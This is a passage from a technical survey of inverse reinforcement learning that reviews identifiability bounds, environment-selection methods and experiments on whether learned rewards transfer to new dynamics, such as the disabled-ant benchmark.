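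Principal angles extend this idea to subspaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the largest, θ_max. The first angle between two transition laws is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. θ₂ is above zero exactly when the rank test succeeds. In the two-state example with β = 0.01, θ₂ is about 0.37 degrees.

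An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can compute these angles before collecting any demonstrations. Guessing them from how different two environments look is unreliable. If environment 2 had β = 0, the probability of reaching state 0 would be 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, but the two subspaces would be identical. Changing every next-state distribution by the same amount only adds a constant to each shaping term, so the second expert's demonstrations would add no new information.

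### Two experts and any new environment

Let d be the distance between two rewards after using shaping to bring them as close together as possible in a given environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent that optimises one reward suffers a loss under the other that satisfies

(σ/2)d² ≤ loss ≤ d²/(2η),

where σ and η are positive constants that depend on the problem. The true and reversed rewards are a distance of 0 apart in environment 1 and about 0.013 apart in environment 2, but 1.51 apart in environment 3.

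Their Theorem 3.10 uses both inequalities. Suppose that each of two experts loses at most ε̂ when judged by the learned reward.

1. By the left-hand inequality, the learned reward is within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one in each expert's environment, apart from shaping.
2. By the geometry of the two subspaces, it is within √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) of the true reward, apart from a constant.
3. A constant is harmless in every environment, so the right-hand inequality limits the loss under any transition law at all.

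The learned reward is therefore ε-transferable to all transition laws, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) grows rapidly as the angle θ₂ shrinks, from 2 at 90 degrees to about 130 at 10 degrees. In the two-state example, it is nearly 100,000. With more than two experts, an engineer can apply the theorem to the pair with the largest θ₂, but this ignores anything the other experts add.

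### One expert and nearby environments

With a single expert, Theorem 3.11 guarantees transfer only to similar environments. Let D be the largest distance between any two rewards the learner considers, and let θ_max be the largest principal angle between the old transition law and the new one. Then the loss in the new environment is at most

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)}.

Better data reduce the first term, but only a more similar environment can reduce the second. The sine of θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) times the spectral norm of the change in the transition matrix. On a 100-square grid with four moves and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 45, so the guarantee covers only small changes.

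The theorem does not contradict Skalse and Abate's worst-case results for small changes in dynamics, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards r(s,a) of limited size.

### The size of the constants

These theorems show how the error grows and shrinks, but the constants in them are enormous. For a soft-optimal expert, 1/(ησ) includes the factor

|A|^(2 + 1/(1−γ)) × exp(2R/((1−γ)λ)),

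where R is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.9, four actions and R = λ = 1, this is 4¹² × e²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁵. The factors left out here are all greater than 1.

To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.01 per step, the learner would need a reward under which each expert lost less than about 10⁻¹⁸. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm for fitting a reward to several experts. It trains a policy in each environment, then raises the reward of state-action pairs that the experts visit more often than these policies do. The number of demonstrations needed per expert grows as 1/ε̂², so the guarantee would require more than 10³⁸ demonstrations from each expert.

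This is a worst-case bound. A soft-optimal expert takes bad actions exponentially rarely, so for some rewards an action almost never appears in the data, and a large error in the learner's estimate of its reward could go undetected. The bound has to cover those cases even if they are unusual. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and leave open how much smaller the constants could be.

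Under the same assumptions, halving λ multiplies the exponential factor by another 5 × 10⁸. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a more consistent expert, because it reveals less about the actions it avoids. The researchers also analyse experts who randomise according to a different measure, Tsallis entropy, which makes bad actions less rare and the constant about 350 million times smaller. However, an engineer cannot choose how an expert randomises.

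### The windy grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested how the angle affects transfer on a 6 × 6 grid with four moves. With probability β, wind pushed the agent one extra square. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten true rewards, each assigning +1 or −1 to ten random state-action pairs. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations per expert from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

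They then optimised each learned reward in two new environments. One had a south wind at full strength. The other had no wind, but each command moved the agent in a new direction, so that "up" moved it right and "right" moved it down. Stronger winds during training gave a larger θ₂, a more accurate reward and a smaller loss in both new environments. The effect was larger with the rearranged commands.

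The experiment supports the theorem's prediction about angles, but it needed a lot of data. For a grid of 36 squares, the largest datasets held one million demonstrations of 100 steps each, or 100 million steps per expert. When θ₂ was small, the result depended heavily on the learner's random starting reward. This is expected when the subspaces are nearly parallel, because the data barely change some parts of the reward from their starting values.

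Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the need for data to overfitting, and suggest describing the reward with fewer parameters. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they studied this approach in a single fixed environment, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They proved that the excess error of the learned policy falls as 1/n with n demonstrations, compared with 1/√n in earlier guarantees. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. The loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so an error of size e in the weights worsens the fit by only about e², and because e falls as 1/√n, the excess error falls as 1/n.

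The new result also drops the 2024 paper's assumption that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. But it measures errors in the reward by their effect on behaviour in the training environment. Shaping does not change that behaviour, so a faster rate in one environment does not by itself make the reward transferable.

### Choosing environments by expected loss

An engineer who can move obstacles in a maze or change the load on a robot can choose the environments in which to observe the expert. Amin and Singh's experimenter also chose the environments, but learned the expert's full policy in each one. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the more realistic case where each chosen environment provides only a few recorded trajectories.

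The learner keeps a range of rewards that could explain the data so far. For each candidate environment, it looks for the policy with the smallest average loss across these rewards, then requests a demonstration in the environment where that loss is largest. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at G or at H. In a maze where one route passes through both, a single policy does well either way, so a demonstration there would help little. If the path forks between G and H, any policy may take the wrong branch, and the expert's choice of branch shows where the goal is.

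In a small maze with three goals and several lava squares, this method located all three goals after two trajectories in each of three mazes. An expert who stayed in the original maze visited only the nearest goal, so more demonstrations there would not have revealed the others.

For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended state-only AIRL to several environments, which share the reward g(s) but each have their own shaping function h. They compared three ways of collecting 50 expert trajectories: in environments the learner chose, in randomly selected environments, or all in the unmodified environment. They then trained new policies on each learned reward in ten unseen environments, scoring them on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (expert performance).

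| Training environments | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the learner | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Selected at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Unmodified only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Variety clearly helped on the three robots. Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and on the swimmer, but random selection scored slightly higher on the other two robots, by less than the uncertainty in the results. In a separate test on the maze, extra trajectories from the unmodified environment brought no significant improvement, while the learner that chose its environments improved until it had about 25 trajectories. (The swimmer is an odd case, because behaviour cloning scored 130 on it without using any reward.)

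Kleine Buening and colleagues give no guarantee about how many demonstrations their method needs. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Choosing environments by information

Villin and colleagues give such a guarantee for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and use the curvature of the optimal value function to measure how much a demonstration reveals about the weights.

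A single choice between L and R shows why curvature measures information. With λ = 1, the value of the choice is

V = log(exp(r(L)) + exp(r(R))),

and its second derivative with respect to r(R) is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert chooses R. This is 0.25 when the expert is undecided, and 0.001 when it chooses R 99.9% of the time. A small change in r(R) would visibly alter an undecided expert's behaviour but hardly affect a decided one, so the undecided expert's choices say far more about r(R). Adding the same number to both rewards raises V in a straight line, with no curvature, and no amount of data can reveal that number.

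With many weights, the curvature is a matrix that gives the information about every combination of them. The matrices from successive demonstrations add up, and the learner uses the total to choose environments in two phases:

1. **Warm-up.** The learner takes the environments in turn. It needs a rough estimate of the reward first, because the curvature depends on the reward.
2. **Active phase.** For each environment, the learner compares the information that a new demonstration would add with the information it already has, for the combination of weights where the ratio is largest. It requests its next demonstration in the environment with the highest ratio.

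The same ratio appears in Villin and colleagues' upper bound on the loss in each environment. The learner therefore selects the environment where, by its own estimate, its current reward may transfer worst.

After the warm-up, the largest loss over the listed environments falls as Õ(1/n), meaning 1/n apart from logarithmic factors. This rate depends on the number of independent weights the environments can reveal, but not on the number of environments. Cycling through the environments has a weaker guarantee, which gets worse as the list grows. If only one environment out of 100 is informative, a learner that cycles through them gets 99% of its demonstrations from uninformative ones.

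For an environment not on the list, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink with n. This term accounts for parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but no listed environment reveals, such as the value of light when a timer controls the lamp in all of them. The principal angle between what the list reveals and what the new environment requires limits the term's size, much as θ_max does in Theorem 3.11.

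### Five times fewer demonstrations

Villin and colleagues report that active selection needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The figure comes from 100 mazes, each a 7 × 7 grid with the same three goals but different walls. After 20 trajectories, the active learner had reduced its largest loss over these mazes to the level that a learner taking turns reached after 100.

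However, this active learner skipped the warm-up, so the theorem does not apply to it. The version with a warm-up matched its performance only after about 60 trajectories. That version had no guarantee either, because the theorem's condition would require millions of warm-up rounds at the experiment's settings, and the researchers used about 33. The difference between the guarantees probably doesn't explain the result either, since active selection has the better bound only when there are more environments than identifiable weights. The experiment had 100 mazes and 245 weights, one for each square and action.

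A second experiment used sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In some sets, the environments differed from each other to a similar degree. In others, some environments were much more unusual than the rest. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
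| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Going from one environment to ten reduced the loss by more than 80% in the evenly varied sets. How the learner chose the environments hardly mattered there, but choosing well made a real difference in the unevenly varied sets. In both columns, a reward learned by IRL in a single environment did worse in new environments than behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's behaviour.

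The table also shows that θ₂ is a limited predictor of transfer. Every method did better with the evenly varied sets, even though θ₂ averaged only about 2 degrees in those sets, compared with 33 degrees in the unevenly varied ones. A large angle means that two experts would determine the reward well if they were observed accurately, but it does not show how many demonstrations that accuracy requires.

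Active selection often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, a kind that Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded as useless. A soft-optimal expert with nothing to gain wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all the squares the expert can reach are equally worthless. This inference depends heavily on the model of the expert. A person in an unsolvable maze might search methodically or give up, and the learner would wrongly interpret either as a preference for certain squares.

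The amounts of data in the maze and windy-grid experiments are hard to compare. Villin and colleagues used at most 100 trajectories in mazes of 49 squares, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used at least 1,000 per expert on a windy grid of 36. Part of the difference probably comes from the learners' initial rewards. On the windy grid, the initial reward was random noise, which the data had to correct. In the mazes, it was zero everywhere, and the true reward was also zero for all but three of the 245 state-action pairs, so any part of the reward that the data did not determine was probably already about right.

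### What the learner must already know

These guarantees assume that the learner knows a good deal in advance:

- **The features.** On a small grid, the learner can use a separate weight for every state and action. On a robot, an engineer has to choose the features, and the reward cannot express anything they leave out.
- **The entropy weight λ.** If the expert's λ is half what the learner assumes, the learner infers a reward twice as large as the true one. Villin and colleagues show that the extra loss grows with the square of the relative error in scale, so a 10% error does about a hundredth of the damage of a 100% error. The error would not affect an agent that maximises reward with no entropy bonus.
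- **The dynamics.** Like the rank tests, Villin and colleagues' calculations used the transition probabilities themselves. Kleine Buening and colleagues' larger experiments needed only simulators.
- **A shared, well-pursued reward.** The rank tests need this too, but both Villin and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for an expert who is not quite soft-optimal, at the price of an additional loss that more demonstrations do not remove.

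All these experiments used demonstrations that included the expert's actions. Kleine Buening and colleagues' larger-scale method needs the actions for the same reason AIRL does. Villin and colleagues' method uses the demonstrations only to sum the features along each trajectory, so if the features depend only on the state, it can use recorded states alone with the same guarantees. None of the experiments tested this, because all of Villin and colleagues' rewards could depend on the action.

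## Do learned rewards work when a new policy is trained on them?

The identification theorems concern whether demonstrations determine the reward, and assume that someone can then compute the best policy for it. In most experiments, the reward is a neural network, and a new policy is trained on it by trial and error. Training on a frozen reward can fail for three reasons. The reward may be ambiguous, so that it fits the expert but favours the wrong behaviour under new dynamics. It may have poor coverage, meaning that its values are arbitrary in states the learner rarely visited while fitting it. Or it may be hard to optimise, so the training algorithm does not find its best policy even though that policy is good.

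Training a new policy in the expert's own environment helps to distinguish reward ambiguity from problems with coverage or optimisation. Ambiguity does no harm there, because every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert has the expert's policy as its soft optimum. If the policy trained alongside the reward imitates the expert well but a new policy fails, the problem must be coverage or optimisation.

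### How adversarial training can leave a bad reward

GAIL and AIRL fit a discriminator to the states that the current policy visits, and the current policy keeps changing. Ni and colleagues point out that if AIRL's discriminator were fully trained at every step, its function f would depend on the current policy π as well as on the expert. Without the restriction to states, f would be

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)),

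where π_E is the expert's policy, and ρ_E and ρ_π are the state marginals of the expert and the current policy. The first term copies the expert's habits. The second draws the policy towards states it neglects, and disappears as the policy improves. Suppose the expert spends 40% of its time in a certain room and an early policy spends 4%. The second term is then log 10, or about 2.3, for being in the room. Once the policy also spends 40% of its time there, the term is zero.

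AIRL learns a separate reward g(s) that is meant to work for training new policies, and it equals the true reward if training reaches its optimum in a suitable environment. But the discriminator can correct g only in states that appear in its training data. In states that neither the expert nor the current policy visits, the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π is 0/0, and any value fits equally well. For example, a running robot soon stops falling over in training, and then nothing keeps the reward for falling low. A new policy falls over at first, and the frozen reward may no longer discourage it.

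Older IRL algorithms avoided this problem by fully retraining the policy after each change to the reward. Most modern ones skip this step to save time. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested the consequences by training a GAIL-style learner with a state-only discriminator on 100 expert trajectories, then training new policies on its final reward in the same environment. The new policies stopped improving well below the expert's level on the hopper, walker and humanoid robots, and their return was negative on the ant.

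*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case with guided cost learning, a 2016 method that estimates the maximum-entropy gradient from samples. A simulated point had to move to the centre of a plane. The policy trained alongside the reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.00 from the goal, after rounding. A new policy trained on the frozen reward, from the same starting positions, ended at 2.07. AIRL scored 0.08 with both policies on this task, so adversarial training doesn't always produce a reward that fails when a new policy is trained on it.

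### Retraining in the original environment

Ni and colleagues ran the same kind of test on rewards learned from a single expert trajectory. They trained the new policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus and reuses old experience stored in a replay buffer. The table shows the returns of each new policy and of the policy trained while the reward was still changing, both as fractions of the expert's return. The f-IRL figures are averages over its three divergences.

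| Method and policy | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, original policy | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, original policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL, original policy | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL, new policy | – | – | −0.03 | – |

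New policies trained on the rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL did about as well as the original ones, and better on the ant. The original ant policies had only ten episodes to adapt to each change in the reward, while the new ones trained to convergence on a fixed reward. Maximum-entropy IRL's low score of 0.54 on the ant may therefore be due more to the policy than to the reward.

AIRL's −0.03 on the half-cheetah is weaker evidence than it looks. This was the version that Ni and colleagues could not get to work, and its original policy had reached only 0.19. The result shows that its training failed, but not that a successful AIRL run leaves a useless reward. (They did not retrain on AIRL's rewards for the other robots, where imitation had failed completely.)

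### The disabled ant

Fu and colleagues introduced the best-known test of retraining policies on a learned reward under new dynamics, the disabled ant. They trained the new policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which learns only from fresh runs of the current policy. Ni and colleagues later repeated the test with soft actor-critic (SAC).

| What the ant received | Training algorithm | Return |
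|---|---|---|
| True reward | TRPO | 315.5 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, state-only reward | SAC | 145.5 |
| f-IRL, state-only reward | SAC | 141.1 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | TRPO | 130.3 |
| AIRL, action-dependent reward | TRPO | −41.4 |
| Whole-trajectory method, state-only reward | TRPO | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | – | −58.8 |

The ant found a new way of moving with three of the learned rewards. With AIRL's state-only reward, it turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. With f-IRL's reward, it propped itself up on its disabled legs. The copied GAIL policy did not move the ant forward.

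Even so, a policy trained on the best learned reward in the table earned only 46% of the return of one trained on the true reward. Ni and colleagues also report a return of 232.5 for f-IRL, or 74%, but that was its best single run, with up to 50 expert trajectories. They left the other methods' figures unchanged, so the comparison shows what f-IRL can sometimes achieve but not that it beats the other methods.

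Maximum-entropy IRL did as well as f-IRL on the disabled ant, and nearly as well when Ni and colleagues retrained policies in the original environments. The choice of divergence, which is f-IRL's main theoretical contribution, therefore seems to matter less for transfer than restricting the reward to states, which both methods do. The AIRL results also suggest this, since removing the restriction lowered the return from 130.3 to −41.4. As in the maze, though, the whole-trajectory method still did poorly with the restriction.

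The figures from the two papers are hard to compare. Ni and colleagues could not reproduce AIRL's score of 130.3, so they copied it from Fu and colleagues. They also copied GAIL's score, but gave it as −29.9, which is its score in the maze with the moving wall, instead of −58.8. The two papers may also have used different numbers of expert trajectories. Fu and colleagues do not state theirs, and Ni and colleagues give 16 in one place and 32 in another.

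A more serious problem is that the true-reward score Ni and colleagues list alongside f-IRL came from TRPO. Transfer error compares two policies trained equally well, so the baseline should be the return SAC would achieve on the true reward, which may be much higher than TRPO's 315.5. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes SAC trained on the true reward, and its vertical axis for the disabled ant runs to 800. The axis range is only rough evidence of SAC's score, and the two simulated ants may not be identical. But if SAC can score that high on the same ant, f-IRL's 141.1 is well below half of what was possible.

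### The algorithm that trains the policy

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and the later paper by Zhang and colleagues directly compared two training algorithms, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Like TRPO, PPO learns from recent runs of the current policy. Either algorithm could train the policy while AIRL learned the reward, and either could train the new policy afterwards, giving four combinations. The tests covered three changes of maze, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long.

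Learning a reward using AIRL with PPO, then training a new policy on it with SAC, worked best in all five tests and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. When AIRL used SAC instead of PPO to learn the reward, new policies did badly whichever algorithm trained them.

This design separates bad rewards from bad optimisation. When the reward comes from AIRL with PPO and only the algorithm that trains the new policy changes, any difference must come from optimisation. SAC was clearly better than PPO at training the new policy, except on one of the mazes, where PPO also did well. Changing only the algorithm used to learn the reward, with SAC training the new policy in both cases, also affected the results, and that difference must come from the reward.

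How well an algorithm imitates the expert is a poor guide to the quality of its learned reward. On four standard robots in unchanged environments, AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came closer to the expert, but its rewards did worse in the transfer tests. For AIRL with PPO, rewards saved at six points late in training all transferred well, so the exact stopping point mattered little.

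The papers give different explanations for SAC's poor rewards, and neither is convincing. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* blames the entropy bonus. Its theorem assumes an expert who maximises reward alone, and finds that AIRL with SAC adds an unwanted term to the reward:

γα × average of log π_E(a'|s'),

where α is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus, and s' and a' are the next state and action. But an expert with one best action in each state takes it with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the unwanted term disappears. An agent with an entropy bonus could not match such an expert anyway.

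A simpler problem is that AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus. If SAC adds its own bonus, as the paper describes, entropy counts twice. Suppose an expert making a single choice picks the better of two actions 80% of the time, and f has correctly converged to log π_E. With an extra bonus of weight 1, the learner would pick the better action only 67% of the time. The discriminator could then still distinguish the learner from the expert, so training would change a reward that was already right.

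Zhang and colleagues instead blame SAC's use of old data. They argue that an algorithm learning from such data must weight each sample by the ratio of the current policy's action probability to the old policy's, and that these ratios make training unstable. But SAC normally uses no such ratios, while PPO does. Evidence against this explanation also comes from Ni and colleagues, who trained f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL with SAC, kept the replay buffer from one reward to the next, and still obtained rewards that new policies could use. The difficulty seems to come from combining SAC with AIRL rather than from learning from old data.

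It is also somewhat unclear which reward the experiments transferred. The theory concerns a state-only reward, but the printed algorithm transfers all of f − log π, which includes the shaping term and the original policy. After perfect training, f − log π would be zero everywhere, so the researchers' code presumably used g alone.

### Keeping old failures in the training data

AIRL and DARL both have ways to keep the reward accurate for the behavior of weak policies as training continues. *OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) went further and trained an AIRL discriminator to distinguish the expert's data from the learner's past experience, stored in a replay buffer.

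This changes what the discriminator has learned by the end of training. Suppose half of the buffer comes from early failures, half comes from a policy that now matches the expert, and the two halves share no states. The ratio of expert to buffer frequencies is then 2 in the expert's states and 0 in the failure states, so a new policy that repeats an early failure still gets a low score. Comparing the expert with the latest policy alone would give a ratio of 1 in the expert's states and no information about the other states.

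Hoshino and colleagues developed OPIRL mainly to reduce the learner's practice time, but they also report that its rewards transferred to tasks on which earlier methods tended to fail. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, OPIRL did worse than AIRL with PPO followed by SAC in all five tests. Like AIRL, OPIRL needs the expert's actions.

Sapora and colleagues combined three changes in a method they call IRL++:

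1. The discriminator trains on every trajectory the learner has ever produced.
2. Five discriminators train on data from five separate policies, and their average is the reward. A state that one discriminator has never seen may be familiar to another.
3. The learner occasionally discards its policy and starts a new one, often at first and less often later. The reward therefore has to cope with beginners repeatedly during training.

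New policies trained on the resulting reward did much better in the original environment than policies trained on the standard reward. IRL++ uses only the states from the demonstrations, so unlike AIRL and OPIRL, it works on recordings that don't include actions.

Xu, Gao and Hsu introduced receding-horizon IRL in 2022 for high-dimensional systems with unknown dynamics. According to Zhang and colleagues, it learns a cost that depends only on the state and withstands noise in both the demonstrations and the controls.

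### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

Szot and colleagues argue that maximum-entropy methods leave poor rewards because of what they optimise. Such methods raise the reward where the expert went and lower it elsewhere, which need not say anything about how to reach the expert's states from a distance. BC-IRL instead adjusts the reward according to what a policy learns from it:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, the reward scores the states it visits, and the policy takes one learning step.
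2. The algorithm measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states.
3. It calculates how a small change in the reward would have altered that difference, by differentiating through the policy's learning step, and adjusts the reward to reduce it.

The first step uses the learner's own states, so it corrects the reward far from the demonstrations. The reward depends only on the state, but the second step needs the expert's actions.

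In the test with the moving point, four demonstrations approached the goal along an X. AIRL learned a high reward on the X and a low one elsewhere, while BC-IRL's reward rose steadily towards the goal from every direction. New policies then started from positions the demonstrations had not covered. Those trained on BC-IRL's reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.36 for exact maximum-entropy IRL, 0.53 for AIRL and 1.04 for f-IRL. With only three runs per method, the figures for AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL are very uncertain (their standard errors exceed the averages). f-IRL clearly failed, although a new policy trained on its reward had reached 0.08 when it started from the original positions.

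Szot and colleagues also used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its gripper to a given point. The demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the tests used larger cubes. The table shows success rates for new policies trained on each frozen reward and for the original policies without further training.

| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL, new policy | BC-IRL, original policy | AIRL, new policy | AIRL, original policy |
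|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 0.55 m | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

In the 0.40-metre cube, both rewards were far more useful than the policies trained alongside them, which supports the case for learning a reward. In the 0.55-metre cube, AIRL's reward was no better than its old policy. This largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the original, so few of its goals were familiar from training.

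These tests changed only the starting points or goals, and kept the dynamics the same as in the expert's environment. The results are therefore evidence about coverage and optimisation. They do not show whether BC-IRL's reward would still work after a change in dynamics, such as disabling two legs.

### Rewards that are hard to optimise

A reward that covers new states badly may be flat or wrong there. Flat regions slow a new policy's learning, but it can still reach the goal if it explores long enough. If the reward is too high in the wrong place, more training only makes the policy better at going there. AIRL's reward for the moving point was flat in the new states. After three times as many training steps, a new policy trained on it ended at an average squared distance of 0.08 from the goal, about as close as from the original starting positions.

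Sapora and colleagues tried to speed up this search with potential shaping. IRL does not favor rewards that are easy to learn from, because rewards that differ only by shaping fit the expert equally well. In theory the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the agent feedback on its progress at each step. But a trained expert's estimate of that function is likely to be accurate only in states the expert visits, and a new policy needs feedback in other states too. In their experiments, shaping with the expert's estimate sped up learning on the ant but slowed it on the hopper, walker and humanoid.

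Their full method, EvIL, uses evolution to search for a better potential. It creates 64 random variations of the current potential, trains a new policy with each, and measures how much reward the policy collects during training. It then moves the potential towards the variations that did best, and repeats this for 300 generations. This takes 19,200 training runs per robot, although most covered only the first fifth of normal training. The method makes sense only if practice is easy to get in simulation and hard to get in the target environment.

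The evolved shaping improved learning on all four robots in the original environment. It also helped on the hopper, walker and ant when the environment replaced 5% of their actions with random ones, and when their limb lengths and joint ranges varied. The learner had seen neither change while inferring the reward. EvIL did better than IRL++ under both changes, and IRL++ did better than behaviour cloning.

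Comparing EvIL with IRL++ separates the effect of optimisation from the effect of the reward unusually well, because both use the same learned reward and shaping cannot change which policy is best for it. This holds even under new dynamics, because EvIL calculates the shaping bonus from the state the robot actually reaches. EvIL still learned faster and reached better final performance, so the policies trained without shaping must have fallen short of the best policy for that reward. Sapora and colleagues found that evolved shaping also sped up learning from the true reward, so a policy can learn slowly even when the reward is correct.

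### What holds back the disabled ant

The low scores on the disabled ant may therefore have different causes. AIRL's score of 130.3 may partly reflect weak optimisation, since Fu and colleagues trained the new policy with TRPO, and Zhang and colleagues found that SAC trained much better policies on AIRL's rewards. This does not explain f-IRL's score of 141.1, which was obtained with SAC. On a healthy ant, a new policy trained on f-IRL's reward reached 82% of the expert's return, so the reward can train a new policy when the dynamics are unchanged. The reward may be unreliable for crawling postures, which a healthy ant rarely adopts, or it may favour postures that were useful only for the old gait. It also cannot fully represent any penalty for effort in the true reward.

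In a simulator, an engineer can narrow down the cause of a failure by training one policy on the true reward and another on the learned reward, both on the disabled ant, and scoring both with the learned reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher, the other policy failed to find the better gait, and shaping or a different algorithm may help. If it scores lower, more training will not help, and the engineer can check whether the states of the better gait came up while the learner was fitting the reward. If they did not, the likely problem is coverage. If they did, the reward is probably ambiguous or leaves out something the expert cared about, and the engineer needs demonstrations under other dynamics or a reward of a different form.
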